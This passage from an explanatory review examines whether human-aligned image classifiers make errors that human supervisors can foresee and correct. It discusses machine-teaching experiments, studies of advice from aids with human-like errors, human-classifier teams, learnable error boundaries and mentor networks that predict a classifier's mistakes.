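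A machine teacher showed the student the label of one example from each category. It chose the example nearest the center of the category. This method assumes that the student will give every other cell the label of the closest example. The researchers varied alignment by shuffling the items on the teacher's copy of the grid. An example near the center of a category on a misaligned teacher's grid could therefore lie at the category's edge on the student's grid, and the student would then draw the boundary in the wrong place.

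Students generally did better with more aligned teachers. Sucholutsky and colleagues report that students did about as well with an error-free teacher whose alignment was 0.3 as with a teacher that had a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8. The pattern was less clear when the categories were columns. In that case, the correlation between alignment and students' accuracy across the six levels of alignment was 0.86 for the dinosaurs but only 0.59, and not significant, for the blank cells. Some people apparently did not expect columns and labeled the grid in tile-like patterns.

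No participant actually had a teacher that made mistakes. The researchers simulated the errors afterwards by changing some of the correct labels at random and scoring the same answers again. If a student is right on a share $A$ of the items, the researchers change a share $e$ of the labels, and each of the other $K-1$ categories is equally likely to replace the correct one, the expected new score is:

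$$A' = (1-e)\,A + e\,\frac{1-A}{K-1}$$

With four categories and 40% of the labels changed, a student who was right 80% of the time drops to about 51%. The comparison between the two teachers therefore measures the harm from misalignment as an equivalent amount of label error. It does not capture how students respond to a teacher's mistakes, since they might ignore a label that does not fit the others or lose confidence in the teacher.

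Learning from a model is also a different task from predicting it. A student succeeds by finding the correct label, even if the model gets it wrong, whereas a person in forward simulation has to predict the model's mistakes too. Alignment could help a student learn the true categories without helping them predict those mistakes.

The teaching result is more relevant when people learn to predict a model from examples of its outputs, as they did with the huskies and wolves. They have to guess what the model will output for a photograph that resembles one they have seen. If people and the model agree on which photographs are alike, people should be able to predict its outputs on the others better from a few examples. They should also predict the model's errors better if it makes similar errors on similar photographs. The simulated errors in the teaching experiment were random, so students had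 no such pattern to learn.

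## What predictable errors are worth to a person supervising the model

The practical case for human-aligned training is that it would make models easier to supervise. A supervisor reviews a classifier's answers and can correct them or pass them to someone else. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model trained on human importance maps relies on the parts of a photograph that people rely on.
2. It therefore makes mistakes that people would make.
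3. People can therefore foresee its mistakes by considering how they would answer.
4. A supervisor who can foresee mistakes will catch more of them.

Harmonized models have more human-like gradient maps, but nobody has shown that they make more human-like mistakes or that people can predict their mistakes better. Even if both were true, supervisors might not catch more mistakes, because that depends on how they predict them.

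### Mistakes that the supervisor shares

Supervisors who foresee a mistake by projecting their own answer believe that answer is right, so they have no reason to correct it. In a task with two labels, the errors they foresee are exactly the ones they share with the model, and their own judgment can correct only the others:

$$P(\text{person right} \mid \text{model wrong}) = 1 - \text{specificity}$$

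The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the person is right on 95% of photographs and the model on 80%.

| Error consistency (kappa) | Model errors the person foresees by projecting | Model errors the person could correct | Photographs that at least one of them gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.3 | about 22% | about 78% | about 96% |
| About 0.35 (the maximum) | 25% | 75% | 95% |

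In the last row, the model is wrong on every photograph that the person gets wrong, so the person would do just as well without it.

With more than two labels, a person and a model can both be wrong but give different answers, and the supervisor can at least see from the disagreement that there is an error. Supervisors can also foresee mistakes they would not make themselves. An experienced dog breeder knows which terriers beginners confuse, and could expect a model with human-like errors to confuse them too. Human-like errors would help such a supervisor, but foreseeing them requires knowing how other people go wrong, and belief projection does not provide that knowledge.

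Another defense of human-like errors is that they do less harm. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, contrast confusing two similar dog breeds with mistaking a dog for a cat or a benign mole for a melanoma. They call the second kind of error "non-human", but acknowledge that people make some of the medical ones too. Their definition therefore reflects how serious an error is more than how human-like it is. A melanoma that most dermatologists would miss is still dangerous, and a dermatologist reviewing the model's diagnosis is unlikely to catch it.

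### Foreseeing difficulty

Supervisors who find a photograph hard can look longer, ask a colleague or send it to an expert, even if their own first answer is wrong.

The results of Folke and colleagues give a rough idea of how useful such warnings could be. Without explanations, a typical participant expected a mistake on about 27% of the classifier's standard errors and 3% of its correct answers. If the same rates held for a classifier that is right on 900 of 1,000 photographs, a supervisor who checked every suspicious answer would find 27 errors in 54 photographs, compared with about five in 54 photographs chosen at random. The supervisor would still miss the other 73 errors, and people might suspect fewer errors in ordinary use, where errors are rarer than in the experiment.

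How hard people find an image helps predict how accurately classifiers will label it, even when the classifiers have had no special alignment training. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared crowd workers with 13 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. They measured an image's difficulty by how long people took to label it and how much people disagreed about the label. Both people and classifiers were less accurate on the images that people found hard.

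Images that were easier for the classifiers were only slightly easier for people. When the researchers ranked images by the classifiers' confidence, the fitted slope between ease and accuracy was 1.00 for classifiers but 0.11 for people. When they ranked images by how many classifiers got them right, the slope for people was 0.08. Many images that are hard for classifiers are therefore not especially hard for people, so a supervisor's own sense of difficulty would give little warning of the classifiers' errors on them.

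Alignment could help supervisors if it made models fail mainly on images that people find hard. Supervisors would then know better where to look, and they could still correct the model if a closer look led them to the right answer. AligNet's training on similarity judgments brought models' uncertainty closer to human difficulty, though not on a classification task. The difficulty measures used by Liu, Wei and colleagues come from groups of people, and one supervisor's impression is probably less reliable.

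### Advice from machines that err like people

*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) tested how people respond to machines that make human-like errors. The three tasks, each with two possible answers, were judging from a photograph whether someone was over 21, predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime, and predicting whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again.

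A preliminary study, in which 305 people answered 50 cases from one of the tasks, showed which cases people usually get wrong. The researchers then created artificial decision aids by taking the correct answers and changing some of them. Human-like aids were wrong on the cases people most often got wrong, complementary aids were wrong on the cases people most often got right, and a third group made random errors. Within each task, the researchers compared aids of equal accuracy, both at the accuracy of a majority vote among people (60% to 76%, depending on the task) and at 84%.

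In the main experiment, 596 people gave a first answer to each case, saw the aid's advice and then gave a final answer. They learned the correct answers for the first 25 cases but not for the last 25, in which they gained or lost $0.10 per answer. The table shows how they responded to advice that contradicted their first answer. The last two rows are rates implied by the paper's regression.

| | Human-like errors | Random errors | Complementary errors |
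|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| Contradicting advice that people followed | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Followed when the advice was right | 47% | 37% | 36% |
| Followed when the advice was wrong | 34% | 21% | 12% |

People were more willing to follow advice that contradicted their own answer when it came from a human-like aid, even if the advice was bad. Complementary aids contradicted people more often, so people still changed more answers overall with those aids. Complementary aids also improved people's accuracy slightly more, but the difference was only just significant and the analysis was exploratory.

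Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that people may trust an aid more if its mistakes resemble their own. Part of the result could also come from which cases each aid gets right. When a human-like aid correctly contradicts someone, the case is usually an easy one, and the person can readily see their slip. A complementary aid tends to be right on cases that mislead most people, so its correct advice looks less convincing. It is wrong on easy cases, where people can confidently reject its advice.

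Human-like aids have an advantage in the worst case, in which people follow all the bad advice and none of the good. The final answer is then right only if the person and the aid were both right at the start. For the person and model in the earlier example, this happens on 76% of photographs if their errors are unrelated and on 80% if their errors overlap as much as possible. However, the same overlap limits how much a good supervisor can achieve.

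Participants rated human-like aids as more predictable than complementary ones, by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. They never had to predict an aid's answer, so the experiment does not show that the human-like aids were in fact more predictable. Participants also estimated that the human-like aids' accuracy was about six percentage points higher, although both kinds were equally accurate. A supervisor with this impression might not check the model's answers carefully enough.

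### Teams that make different mistakes

Liu, Wei and colleagues show how much a person can contribute when a model's errors differ from their own. Crowd workers classified about 82% of the images correctly, and the 13 classifiers trained on crowd workers' labels classified 84.5% to 90.0% correctly. Despite this training, the classifiers' errors were much more like one another's than like people's. This held when the researchers trained classifiers on different people's labels or used different network architectures.

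The researchers then paired a classifier with a person. The team used the classifier's answer if the classifier's confidence was above a threshold, and the person's answer otherwise. One standard classifier was right on 84.96% of the images by itself. The table shows the team's accuracy when this classifier had different partners, along with the accuracy of an ideal team that is right whenever either member is.

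| Partner | Partner's accuracy | Team using the confidence rule | Ideal team |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 81.88% | 90.05% | 95.82% |
| Majority vote of three people | 90.97% | 93.15% | 97.13% |
| Best available classifier | Varies | 87.33% | 92.34% |

The person was less accurate than the classifier, but together they did better than either alone. In the ideal team, the partner classifier added less than the person did, although it was right on 89.95% of the images. The figures imply that the person was right on about 72% of the first classifier's errors, compared with 49% for the partner classifier. They also imply a kappa of about 0.10 between the first classifier and the person, and about 0.56 between the two classifiers.

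In these teams, the classifier's confidence determined when to use the person's label, so nobody had to predict the classifier. The label helped because the person often got those images right. If the classifier were trained to make the same errors that people make, their labels would help less, even if the classifier became easier to predict.

The experiment has limits as a model of supervision. The workers labeled the images without seeing the classifier's answers, whereas a supervisor who sees an answer first may be swayed by it. The researchers also chose the threshold by comparing accuracy on the test images, so the gains may be slightly smaller on new images. The best classifier gained only 2.71 percentage points from a human partner, so people may add less as models improve.

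### Errors that people can learn

People can learn from experience to predict a model's errors, even when those errors don't resemble human ones. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the division between the inputs a model gets right and those it gets wrong. It studies which error boundaries people can learn, using a game in which Mechanical Turk workers inspected objects on an assembly line.

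For each object, a machine named Marvin recommended whether to call it defective. Players could accept the recommendation or press a button that computed the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for using the button. If $p$ is the probability that Marvin is right, accepting pays off on average only if:

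$$0.04\,p - 0.16\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, } p > 0.8$$

Players could not work out for themselves which objects were defective, because the researchers had generated the rule for defects at random. To score well, they had to learn when Marvin made mistakes. In one version, it was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and eventually realized that color did not matter.

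Simplicity was one of two properties that made the errors easier to learn. Players scored higher when a single combination of features, such as "red and square", described all the errors than when it took two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Scores also tended to fall as the number of visible features increased, because players had more possible rules to consider.

The other property was consistency. Players still learned the rule, though more slowly, when Marvin was wrong on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fit it and right on all others. But when Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fit the rule and 15% of the others, players chose correctly only about half the time and barely improved. Some of this failure may reflect a weaker incentive, since a player who followed the rule perfectly in this version would earn an average of only 1 cent for each accepted recommendation,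 instead of 4.

People do not confuse small circles with other objects, so these errors were not human-like, but they were still predictable. A supervisor can foresee such errors and correct them. The same is true of the classifier that recognized wolves by the snow. A person who knows its rule can predict that it will call a husky in the snow a wolf, and can see that the animal is a husky. Human-aligned training could improve the model by removing these errors, but the remaining errors might follow no rule that a supervisor could learn.

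Photographs are much harder than this game because they do not come with a short list of features, and a supervisor rarely learns the right answer after every decision. The study of the game also had only 25 players in each condition. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, but this may also have removed people who tried and could not learn the rule. More recent evidence is scarce, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

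What people learn about a model can also become outdated. Bansal and colleagues found in earlier work that an update can make a model more accurate but the team of person and model less accurate, if the new version fails where people had learned to trust the old one. Retraining a classifier on human importance maps while it is in use would carry the same risk.

### Networks that predict another network's errors

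Supervisors might not need to anticipate errors themselves if software can do it for them. Han and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, trained one network, the mentor, to predict whether another network, the mentee, would label an image correctly. The mentor sees only the image. It estimates the probability that the mentee assigns to each label, and separately predicts whether the mentee's answer is right. Training minimizes this loss:

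$$L = \alpha L_r + (1-\alpha)L_d, \qquad \alpha = \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^q$$

Here $L_d$ penalizes differences between the estimated and actual label probabilities, and $L_r$ penalizes wrong predictions about whether the mentee is right. The weight $\alpha$ grows from near 0 to 1 over the $N$ rounds of training, where $n$ is the current round and $q$ controls how fast $\alpha$ grows. The mentor therefore starts by imitating the mentee and gradually shifts to predicting its errors.

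Mentors learned most from adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the mentee fail. The best design, SuperMentor, trained only on such images. Han and Zhang measured its performance by averaging its accuracy on the mentee's correct answers and its accuracy on the mentee's errors, so guessing gives 50%. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the mentee, SuperMentor scored 70.4%, compared with 66.7% for the best existing method.

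An important weakness doesn't show up in that average. The table compares SuperMentor with a much simpler method that predicts an error whenever the mentee's confidence in its answer is 0.7 or lower.

| Images | SuperMentor | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Photographs with noise, blur, spatter or altered color (average) | 69.0% | 73.2% |
| Adversarial images (average of four methods) | 71.6% | 56.1% |

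For photographs, SuperMentor's advantage comes entirely from adversarial images. A supervisor who deals with ordinary photographs would do better with the classifier's own confidence score, which requires no second network. On unaltered images of colorectal tissue, however, SuperMentor scored 88.5%, compared with 85.3% for the next best method.

On the same balanced measure, people in the experiment by Yang and colleagues scored about 59% without explanations and 61% with examples and saliency maps. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the photographs differed and the people had not trained on thousands of the classifier's errors. Still, it suggests that there are more accurate ways to anticipate errors than relying on people's predictions.

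Training a mentor requires many labeled images, and SuperMentor's method also requires access to the mentee's internal workings to create the adversarial images. SuperMentor was less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images, with 62.2% accuracy on artistic renditions and 62.6% on sketches. It predicts only whether the mentee will be wrong, so someone still has to find the right answer.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates automate part of the correction as well. One small model uses the classifier's label probabilities to flag likely errors. Another estimates whether a flagged error crosses a serious boundary, such as the one between benign and malignant. If so, the system switches to the most probable label on the other side. This reduced serious errors by 34.1% on images of skin lesions and by 12.6% on images of prostate tissue. But only 66% of the flagged skin images and 49% of the flagged prostate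 images were actual errors, so switching labels can also turn right answers into wrong ones. A supervisor who reviewed the flagged images could prevent some of these new errors, if they did not make the same mistakes as the system.
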